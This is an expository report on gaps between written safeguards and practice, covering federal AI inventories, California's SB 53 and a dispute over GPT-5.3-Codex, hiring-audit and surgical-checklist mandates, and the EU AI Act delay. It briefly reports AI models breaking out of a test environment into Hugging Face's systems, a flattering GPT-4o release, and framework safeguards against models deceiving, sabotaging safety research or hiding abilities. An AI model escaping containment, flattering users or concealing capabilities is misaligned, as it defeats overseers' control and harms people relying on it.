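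An inspector can discover that a test was never run by asking for the results, but discovering that a test is useless is harder because someone has to find out what happened to the applicants who took it. Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling, in which organisations carry out policies that don't achieve their purpose, to spread as outside monitoring made policies harder to ignore. Stricter enforcement could therefore replace reviews that nobody performs with reviews that take up staff time and still prevent nothing.

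Formal policy can become decoupled from practice without anyone acting in bad faith. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* examined the compliance plans of 42 federal agencies. Of these plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, but only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how those worked. Two thirds of the agencies also reported barriers to responsible use, most often a shortage of resources, expertise or technical infrastructure. Some of the gap probably exists because agencies had set up a committee but did not yet have the people to do its work.

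### Reviews and safeguards in 1,757 federal AI uses

US agencies must publish an annual inventory of most of their AI uses, so the federal government is one of the few places where outsiders can check many AI uses for compliance that exists only on paper. *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment* (dos Santos and Mosconi, 2026) analysed 1,757 uses from this inventory, together with a database of AI incidents and a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Agencies reported internal review approval for a majority of the uses but substantive safeguards for only a small fraction, a pattern the paper calls "governance theater".

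The study separates an agency's ability to govern AI ("trust readiness") from its ability to put AI into operation ("integration readiness"). Integration readiness better predicted whether a system was in use. When dos Santos and Mosconi split trust readiness into surface approvals and substantive safeguards, they found that approvals were associated with more deployment and safeguards with less. A single governance score would have hidden this, because the two relationships partly cancel out. Dos Santos and Mosconi also trace governance failures to systems from outside vendors, which agencies often lack the access or contractual rights to evaluate.

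The inventory may misrepresent both the reviews and the safeguards. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) lists the inventory questions, and the one closest to an internal review is whether information about the system "has been made available for review and feedback within the agency". An agency could truthfully answer yes even if nobody had read the information or had the power to reject the system. If the study relied on this question, many of its "approvals" were weaker than the word suggests.

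The questions about safeguards covered only uses that could affect people's rights or safety. In December 2024 there were 227 of these, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Even if all of them had undergone an independent evaluation, 87% of the 1,757 uses would have reported none, so this restriction alone could explain a small fraction. It could also help explain why uses with safeguards were less likely to be deployed, because riskier systems may take longer to launch for other reasons.

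The study found that governance was still shallow when uses were sorted by risk. Official figures for the riskier group look much better. In *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), the federal chief information officer reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Yet 206 of the 227 had received extensions of up to a year to comply, most often for those same two requirements and for reducing emerging risks. Agencies had to request extensions by mid-October and the figures are for mid-December, so some may have finished the work in between. The figures also don't measure the quality of the assessments.

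Some later entries suggest that the quality was poor. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) followed the inventory from 2023 to 2025. In many entries, the Department of Justice answered every question about safeguards by saying that the system's owner had relied on the department's governance practices. The Department of Homeland Security listed a résumé-screening tool that was already in use, and wrote that an impact assessment would later identify its potential impacts. Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of high-impact uses.

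Agencies may also do more than they report. In 2025, they left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 high-impact uses in operation, 94 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. FedScoop found that around the April 2026 deadline, the department filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 uses and withdrew four from operation. It may have done the work earlier without reporting it, done it for the deadline, or completed only the form. Neither the blanks nor the new answers reliably show whether the safeguards were in place.

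Agencies also leave out whole systems. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites independent audits that found substantial under-reporting. If agencies are least likely to list the systems they have reviewed least, the inventory would make their governance look better than it is. The two kinds of under-reporting would then bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

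An agency can also avoid the questions by reclassifying a system. Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 with their entries for 2025, and found that 44 were no longer in the high-impact category. Agencies had moved 28 of the 44 directly to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of those. Some reclassifications are probably right. For example, the Department of Energy removed two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant that doesn't fit the high-impact category well. But when an agency gives no reason, readers can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding the questions.

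### How departures from a rule become normal

A review can also get weaker while everyone follows the procedure. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against it because they feared that the cold could make rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them.

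Engineers had found damage to these seals, called O-rings, after earlier flights and had documented it openly. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Vaughan developed the idea of the *normalisation of deviance* from this case. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that pressure from a delayed launch schedule had also reversed the burden of proof. People once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

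The 24 successful shuttle flights before *Challenger* was lost were weak evidence for that belief. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind such disasters are now at work in AI development. Events at AI organisations support them to different degrees:

| Mechanism | Evidence from AI | What remains an analogy |
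|---|---|---|
| Production pressure, which makes caution costly | OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease | One launch cannot show that the burden of proof has shifted across the industry |
| False assurance from past success | AISI kept a decision on internet access that it had made for weaker models | AISI is a government body, so this does not show that commercial developers relax rules after safe releases |
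| Structural secrecy, in which divisions between teams block information | The people who handled OpenAI's security incident in July 2026 did not know what another team had seen in May | The information got lost, but nobody is known to have come to accept the danger |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Developers write their own safety frameworks and judge whether they have met them | Outside oversight of AI is new, so there was little to erode |

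The evidence is strongest for structural secrecy, because OpenAI itself described the lapse. The evidence is weaker that the burden of proof at AI companies has already shifted as it did at NASA. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for this claim, three of them from 2018 or earlier, including a theoretical model of an AI race. Such works can explain why companies might put speed first, but they cannot show what happens in launch meetings today.

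Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". They chose disasters with unusually full records, which show how the process works but not how often it ends in catastrophe. They also accept that AI developers know more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but doubt that this awareness is enough.

One proposed way to test the theory is to examine how developers revise their published safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, whereas if deviance is becoming normal, the rules should get looser after competitors' launches. The two can be hard to separate because a rival's release can also provide new information about what is safe. Researchers would need to read the reasons a company gives for each change and check whether it already had those reasons before the rival's launch.

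### Frameworks that California makes binding

The big AI developers began publishing *safety frameworks* voluntarily. A framework describes which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and to report incidents.

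The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The company must describe how it sets thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and manages models that it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

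SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds and decide what happens when a model crosses them. This lets the rules keep up with the technology but also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a specific promise is easier to break. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

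### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of these duties came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level and applied the classification as a precaution.

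The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework and therefore California law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

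OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that its tests had found no such autonomy in the model and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

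Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the launch. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

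OpenAI thus assumed that the model was highly capable in cybersecurity without having proof, but concluded that it lacked autonomy even though there was no definitive test for this. Its experts may have had good reasons for both judgements, but the second removed the need for extra safeguards, so it deserved at least as much caution as the first.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, though the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and justify the change if its system card materially changed the framework's requirement, but not if the card only explained what the framework had always meant.

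The Midas Project has the better argument about procedure, because OpenAI could easily have clarified the sentence before the release. Whether OpenAI broke the law is less clear and depends on how a court would read the framework. The allegation doesn't show that the missing safeguards made the model dangerous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A similar argument arose in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internal model seemed to meet the framework's criteria for "Critical" cybersecurity capability, a level at which OpenAI must have certain safeguards before it continues development. The model's actions gave outsiders better evidence of its abilities than they had in February, but they still had to rely on OpenAI to decide whether it met the criteria.

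### What auditors in Illinois could find

Under its law SB 315, Illinois will go further than California by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An auditor with access to internal records could find many cases of policy–practice decoupling, such as a test that a company's framework promises but the company never ran, or an approval that a manager signed after the launch. In the Codex dispute, an auditor could check whether staff interpreted the framework as OpenAI now does in documents from before February 2026. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if staff had planned for months on the assumption that the safeguards applied only to models with both cyber capability and autonomy, but it would look like an excuse if that interpretation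 first appeared days before the release.

Means–ends decoupling would be harder to detect. An auditor can confirm that a model scored below a threshold without knowing whether the threshold is in the right place or whether the test measures the danger. OpenAI's substitute tests of autonomy might pass an audit because staff ran them as planned. To judge the tests, the auditor would need to run different ones or compare the results with what the model later did. Barkett and colleagues point out that the necessary expertise accumulates mostly inside the companies that build the models.

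An annual audit would also come too late to stop a fast-moving problem. OpenAI's test incident lasted about two months, from the first internet access to its discovery. An auditor arriving afterwards could still ask why the warning in May had not reached the people who needed it, if someone had written the warning down. Unrecorded discussions would be much harder to reconstruct.

Auditors need independence as much as access. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. An AI auditor who depends on a developer for future contracts could face similar pressure. A regulator could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor or having a second firm repeat part of the audit.

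### When outsiders can hold an organisation to its word

An empty promise can become a real one if outsiders can enforce it, although Meyer and Rowan's theory can make formal commitments sound worthless. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule only because OpenAI had published it. The company then had to explain publicly how it interpreted the rule, and a prosecutor had the legal power to test that explanation.

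The April 2026 federal deadline shows that outside pressure can change practice, though not everywhere. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the standards, and NASA said it had removed non-compliant uses. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy moved some systems out of the high-impact category. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update when FedScoop checked. Much of this comes from the agencies' own statements, but withdrawing a system is more convincing than filling in a form, because staff have to stop using it.

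Deadlines work better when organisations cannot escape them by quietly reclassifying their systems. Das and colleagues recommend that agencies explain every reclassification, naming the office responsible, giving the evidence and stating whether the system or only the criteria changed. They also want earlier versions to remain public. Lawmakers could adapt this for developers' frameworks by requiring a company, before it releases a model, to publish any new interpretation of its framework that removes a safeguard. SB 53 gives companies up to 30 days to publish even a change they acknowledge, and many people may already be using the model by then.

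Outsiders also need evidence that companies do not publish, and SB 53 offers a way to get some of it. Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks can report violations to the attorney general, and companies may not retaliate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. An employee who knew that a safety review had not taken place could therefore alert the attorney general without waiting for the next annual audit.

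## What happened when safeguards were made compulsory

SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether making voluntary safety frameworks compulsory prevents harm. Four other cases offer more evidence, although only two concern AI. Hospitals in many countries adopted a surgical checklist, often under orders. New York City required employers to publish audits of their hiring software. The European Union passed rules for high-risk AI and then postponed them. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut pollution by an amount the industry said it could not achieve. For each case it helps to know what evidence existed beforehand, what the rule required, who had to do the work and what was measured afterwards.

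### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which surgical teams confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are physical checks, such as whether the patient received antibiotics in the past hour. Others make people talk to each other, such as having everyone give their name and role and having the surgeon say how much blood the patient might lose.

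Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, including ones in Toronto, London, Manila and rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication from 11.0% to 7.0%.

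The hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local researcher to lead the project, support from its management and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties. The central team told each hospital where its existing practice was weak, sent a training video, held a teleconference and visited in person. Each hospital used the checklist in at most four operating rooms.

It is less clear how the checklist worked. The researchers tracked six basic safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But at one hospital in a rich country, that share stayed at 94% after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team introductions and briefings, which the study could not measure, may explain that drop. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement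 did not depend on whether an observer was in the room, but staff presumably knew about the study either way, and there was no control group.

Haynes and colleagues wrote that further study should establish how the checklist worked and how long its effect would last in particular settings. The senior author, surgeon Atul Gawande, sounded more certain in Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), saying there should be "no time wasted" in introducing checklists. Four countries had national programmes by then. Hospitals in England and Wales had to adopt the checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*.

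### The same idea in 101 hospitals

From July 2010, the health ministry of Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, but did not require them to train their teams first. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist.

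| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 101 Ontario hospitals (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not statistically significant) |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not statistically significant) |
| Help for staff | Local leader, training and a visit from the central team | Materials available, and most hospitals ran some kind of education, but no compulsory team training |
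| Evidence of use | Researchers tracked six safety steps | Hospitals reported their own use, at 98% or more after June 2010 |

Ontario's rates were lower from the start, partly because about 60% of its operations were day surgery, compared with 10% in the eight hospitals. This does not explain why Ontario's rates hardly changed.

One possible explanation is that teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, which draws on an editorial by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, also casts doubt on how often Ontario's hospitals said they used the checklist.

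Incomplete use of the checklist could have hidden a real reduction in deaths in Ontario, but it explains the result for complications less well. Deaths fell by 47% in the eight hospitals. If completed checklists had the same effect in Ontario, incomplete ones had none, and teams completed them as often as the Dutch hospital did, deaths would have fallen by about 18%. That is compatible with Ontario's 95% confidence interval, which runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. By the same reasoning, complications should have fallen by about 14%, but the interval excludes a fall of more than about 10%. A real benefit could have been hidden there only if teams completed the checklist in only about a quarter of operations or if, as Urbach and colleagues accept is possible, the hospitals' administrative records obscured the change.

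There is little support for another explanation, that teams needed longer to get used to the checklist. The second measurement began only three months after the checklist was introduced, but the results were similar when Urbach and colleagues tried longer and shorter periods, and hospitals that had started earlier did no better than late starters. Habits could still have changed over several years, which this study would not have detected.

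The original result may also have overstated the benefit. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. Successful hospitals are more likely to publish their results. In Ontario, complications rose significantly at three hospitals and fell significantly at six, so a study of any one of those six alone would have shown a success.

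Urbach and colleagues subtitled their follow-up article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?", and the checklists were probably both. A later randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals also found fewer complications with the checklist, so the benefit in the first study was probably not just an artefact of its design. But *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

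Programmes that gave hospitals more support have done better than Ontario's. In South Carolina, hospitals could join a voluntary programme that helped them adapt the checklist, test it on a small scale and coach their teams. A group including Haynes and Gawande reported in 2017 that deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme. At the state's 44 other hospitals, the rate went from 3.50% to 3.71%, a change that could be due to chance. Unlike the 2009 study, this one had a comparison group, but hospitals that finish a demanding voluntary programme may well be better run in other ways.

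Scotland introduced the checklist in all its acute hospitals as part of a national safety programme, so the result does not depend on which hospitals volunteered. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study that linked the checklist to a 37% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients, with no similar improvement among other patients. Other parts of the programme may have contributed to the fall, but the result suggests that a checklist can help a whole country if hospitals get more than an instruction to use it.

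### Audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Unlike with the checklist, no trial had tested the audits, so nobody had shown that they reduce discrimination.

The law applies to employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote. Every year, they must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity, and publish a summary. They must also tell candidates about the tool. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

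$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women to the next round, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, though other laws against discrimination apply.

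An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two companies can use the same software to rank applicants, but only one may need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

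This does not mean that the other 95% broke the law. The compliance rate is

$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{\text{covered employers that posted an audit}}{\text{all covered employers}}$$

and nobody outside the companies knows the denominator. If the law covered all 267 employers, the rate would be 5%. If it covered a fifth of them, including those that posted, the rate would be 26%, and if it covered only the 14, it would be 100%. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have decided that it is exempt, or have an audit that it prefers to hide. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

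The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But these limits matter less than the missing denominator, which a larger sample would not supply.

The published audits probably also make hiring software look fairer than it is. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. *Null Compliance* explains that withholding an audit could be rational because the fine is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or about $550,000 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

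At least one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That might protect applicants from biased software, but the human recruiters who replace it could be more biased, and the law doesn't require their decisions to be audited. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 audit reports, covering 116 audits, for the whole city.

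Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, although applicants rarely know that software rejected them. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. Auditors had called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

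The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had an official workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither. It had picked the 32 from lists of companies that had already published audits, so the review covered only employers that had made some effort to comply.

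The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because a department whose hotline loses three quarters of test complaints could see little evidence of violations even if they were common. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

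*Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that it rarely happens. If the Comptroller is right, the city could improve enforcement without changing the law.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner known for tough enforcement. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the early priorities. The City Council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25* (2026). Such a study would have been more useful before the audit duty began, because it could have supplied the missing denominator, the number of employers using these tools.

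### The European Union's postponement

The European Union postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, before they took effect. Under the original Act, they would have applied to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products covered by other safety laws from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the July 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

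The main official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy for high-risk systems, and the standards are supposed to explain how a company can achieve and demonstrate them. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and many member states were late in appointing the authorities that would supervise companies. Without standards, a small firm selling recruitment software would have had to guess what was good enough, and in some countries it would have had no supervisory authority to ask.

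In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause.

The Commission had first proposed a flexible start date for the duties, six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates that now apply. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. A flexible date means companies don't have to comply without guidance, but it also creates an incentive to delay the standards, which companies' own employees help to write. A fixed date removes that incentive, although the standards may be late again.

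Civil society groups opposed the delay because people would have to wait longer for protection from harmful decisions about jobs, credit and public services. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Critics also argued that the delay penalises companies that prepared on time and encourages others to expect another delay.

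The most serious objection to the later start is that it exempts more systems. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have to comply eventually. Any system that a company launches during the extra 16 months can therefore stay outside the rules for as long as its design stays much the same.

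The Commission was right that companies need to know what an accuracy requirement means before they can meet it. But employers do not need a technical standard to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide whether they get the job, and the amendment postponed that duty with the rest. The delay also postpones any evidence of whether the requirements work, because nobody can measure their effect until they apply.

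### Car pollution limits that the industry said it could not meet

In 1970 Congress set emissions limits that no mass-produced car could meet. Cars from the 1975 model year had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 rules allowed. From the 1976 model year, cars also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars. Congress based these limits on what it thought public health required, not on what engineers had achieved. Such regulation is called *technology-forcing* because companies have to develop the means of compliance after the rule is made.

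The most promising device was the catalytic converter, which uses metals such as platinum to help turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Inventors had built converters since the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined them, and nobody had shown that they would last for years in ordinary cars. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law could stop car production after 1 January 1975.

Congress had reason to doubt such warnings. Carmakers had said they needed until the 1967 model year to control exhaust emissions, but after California approved devices from independent suppliers in 1964, they found they could fit their own equipment to 1966 models. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. By early 1973, Honda had an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter.

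The work fell mainly on a few large manufacturers, which controlled the design of their cars. They could not solve the lead problem themselves, so in 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered larger petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. The EPA tested emissions in its own laboratory, and a manufacturer could not legally sell a model without an EPA certificate. Manufacturers could be fined up to $10,000 for each uncertified car they sold.

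The industry still missed the original deadlines:

| Pollutant | Original deadline (model year) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | The full limit applied from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | The full limit applied from 1981, with temporary waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | Congress set a weaker limit for 1981, and a limit at the original level began to phase in only in 1994 |

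The EPA refused the first request for an extra year in 1972. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in 1973, partly because it thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one. If the EPA refused and the technology failed, factories might close, whereas a year's delay would add only a little pollution. The EPA then granted the extra year but set interim limits, with stricter ones in California. These limits were strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. Further delays followed during the energy crisis, but by then the converters were already in use.

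Some drivers and at least one manufacturer got around the rules. Leaded petrol was cheaper, so some drivers forced it into cars that needed unleaded fuel and ruined their catalytic converters. The law required a narrower filler opening to prevent this, but it didn't stop them. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory test and reduce their emissions only then. Independent researchers had exposed the difference with an end-to-end test, measuring exhaust on the road.

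The catalytic converter is also a famous example because it succeeded. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars large carmakers sold there in 1998 produce no emissions, but it dropped the target in 1996 because batteries were not good enough. A strict deadline can speed up a technology that is nearly ready, but the 1970 law is poor evidence that a deadline can produce any technology a legislature wants.

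### Which conditions differed

| | Shown beforehand | Required | Who had to do the work | Measured afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist in Ontario | Large benefit in eight hospitals with support | Public reports on use of the checklist | Surgical teams, at every operation | Use, as reported by hospitals; researchers later studied deaths and complications |
| Local Law 144 | No evidence of an effect on discrimination | A yearly audit and a notice, with no minimum result | Employers, often without access to the software's inner workings | Very little by the city; researchers counted published audits |
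| EU high-risk duties | No trial of the requirements as a whole | Risk management, oversight and other duties, now postponed | Providers and deployers, with standards bodies and national authorities to guide them | Nothing yet |
| US car emissions | Prototypes that did not last | A maximum amount of each pollutant per mile | A few carmakers, with oil companies supplying the fuel | Emissions from test cars, before sale |

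The strength of the earlier evidence does not explain the results. The checklist had by far the strongest evidence that it worked technically, yet it produced no clear benefit in Ontario, while the car limits succeeded with a device that nobody had yet made durable. Ontario lacked evidence from ordinary hospitals with no visiting researchers.

A bigger difference is what each rule measured. The EPA measured pollution. Ontario's ministry asked for reports that teams had used a checklist, and it got them for nearly every operation. New York City asked for a document. A hospital or an employer could satisfy these rules without making anyone safer, whereas a carmaker had to reduce emissions or cheat. Regulators can't always measure harm so directly. Deaths after surgery are rare enough that a small hospital's rate depends heavily on chance, and a rule that punished a high rate might lead surgeons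 to refuse the sickest patients. But Ontario could have sent observers to a sample of operations to see whether teams were talking to each other.

The converter and the checklist also differed in how much repeated human effort they needed. A converter fitted at the factory cleans the exhaust on every journey as long as the driver uses the right fuel. A checklist needs the surgical team's attention at every operation, and the Ontario hospitals performed more than 100,000 operations every three months. A watermark that an AI generator adds automatically is more like the converter, and human review of flagged conversations is more like the checklist. Ontario's experience suggests that a law requiring human review will achieve little unless companies also give reviewers training and time.

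Unlike carmakers, New York's employers could decide for themselves that the rules did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* proposes to close this gap by covering any tool that produces a simple score or ranking of applicants, however the employer uses it. It also recommends putting all the audits in one public repository. A smaller change would be to require every large employer that advertises jobs in the city to file a one-page statement saying where its audit is or why it does not need one. Some employers would file false statements, but failing to file would be a violation that the city could detect without a complaint.

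The EPA and the EU both gave companies more time because the technology was uncertain or because others had not yet supplied what the companies needed. The EPA set interim limits, which led carmakers to fit converters to millions of cars and showed engineers which problems remained. The EU postponed all its high-risk duties together, so companies don't have to try any of them until late 2027. It could have kept the original date for the duties that need no standard and delayed only the others.

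## How to assess organisational feasibility before requiring a safeguard

*Organisational feasibility* is whether the organisations concerned can and will carry out a safeguard properly, given their staff, money, incentives and dependence on others. To help assess this before their rules took effect, Ontario could have tried the checklist in a few ordinary hospitals, and New York City could have counted the employers that use hiring software.

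A lawmaker or standards body can make such an assessment in seven steps:

1. Name the effect that the safeguard should finally have on people.
2. List everyone who has to act, and every point where one of them hands something to another.
3. Find out what it would cost each of them, what they would gain or lose, and whether they have the skill and authority to do it.
4. Measure how often each step works now, or estimate it and give a range.
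5. Run a pilot of the whole chain in ordinary organisations.
6. Check that the regulator can tell when the safeguard has failed.
7. Require the safeguard, stage it, redesign it or drop it.

Researchers in health care and public policy use most of these methods separately, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on an AI rule. The sequence is more likely to reveal a weak step than to predict an exact success rate.

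### From the final effect to the people who do the work

A proposed rule might require a caseworker to review every welfare claim that software rejects. If the lawmaker defines success as a completed review, an office can succeed by having someone click "confirm" on every case. The office has to find and overturn wrong rejections if success instead means that fewer eligible people lose their benefits. A researcher can check whether it does by re-examining a sample of claims.

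When software rejects an eligible claimant, several people have to act before the claimant gets the money. The software company has to supply the reasons for the rejection, and the caseworker has to compare them with the file and spot the mistake. A supervisor may have to approve the change, and the payments office has to carry it out. Listing these steps often reveals that someone lacks a permission they need. For example, the contract may not entitle the office to see the software's reasons.

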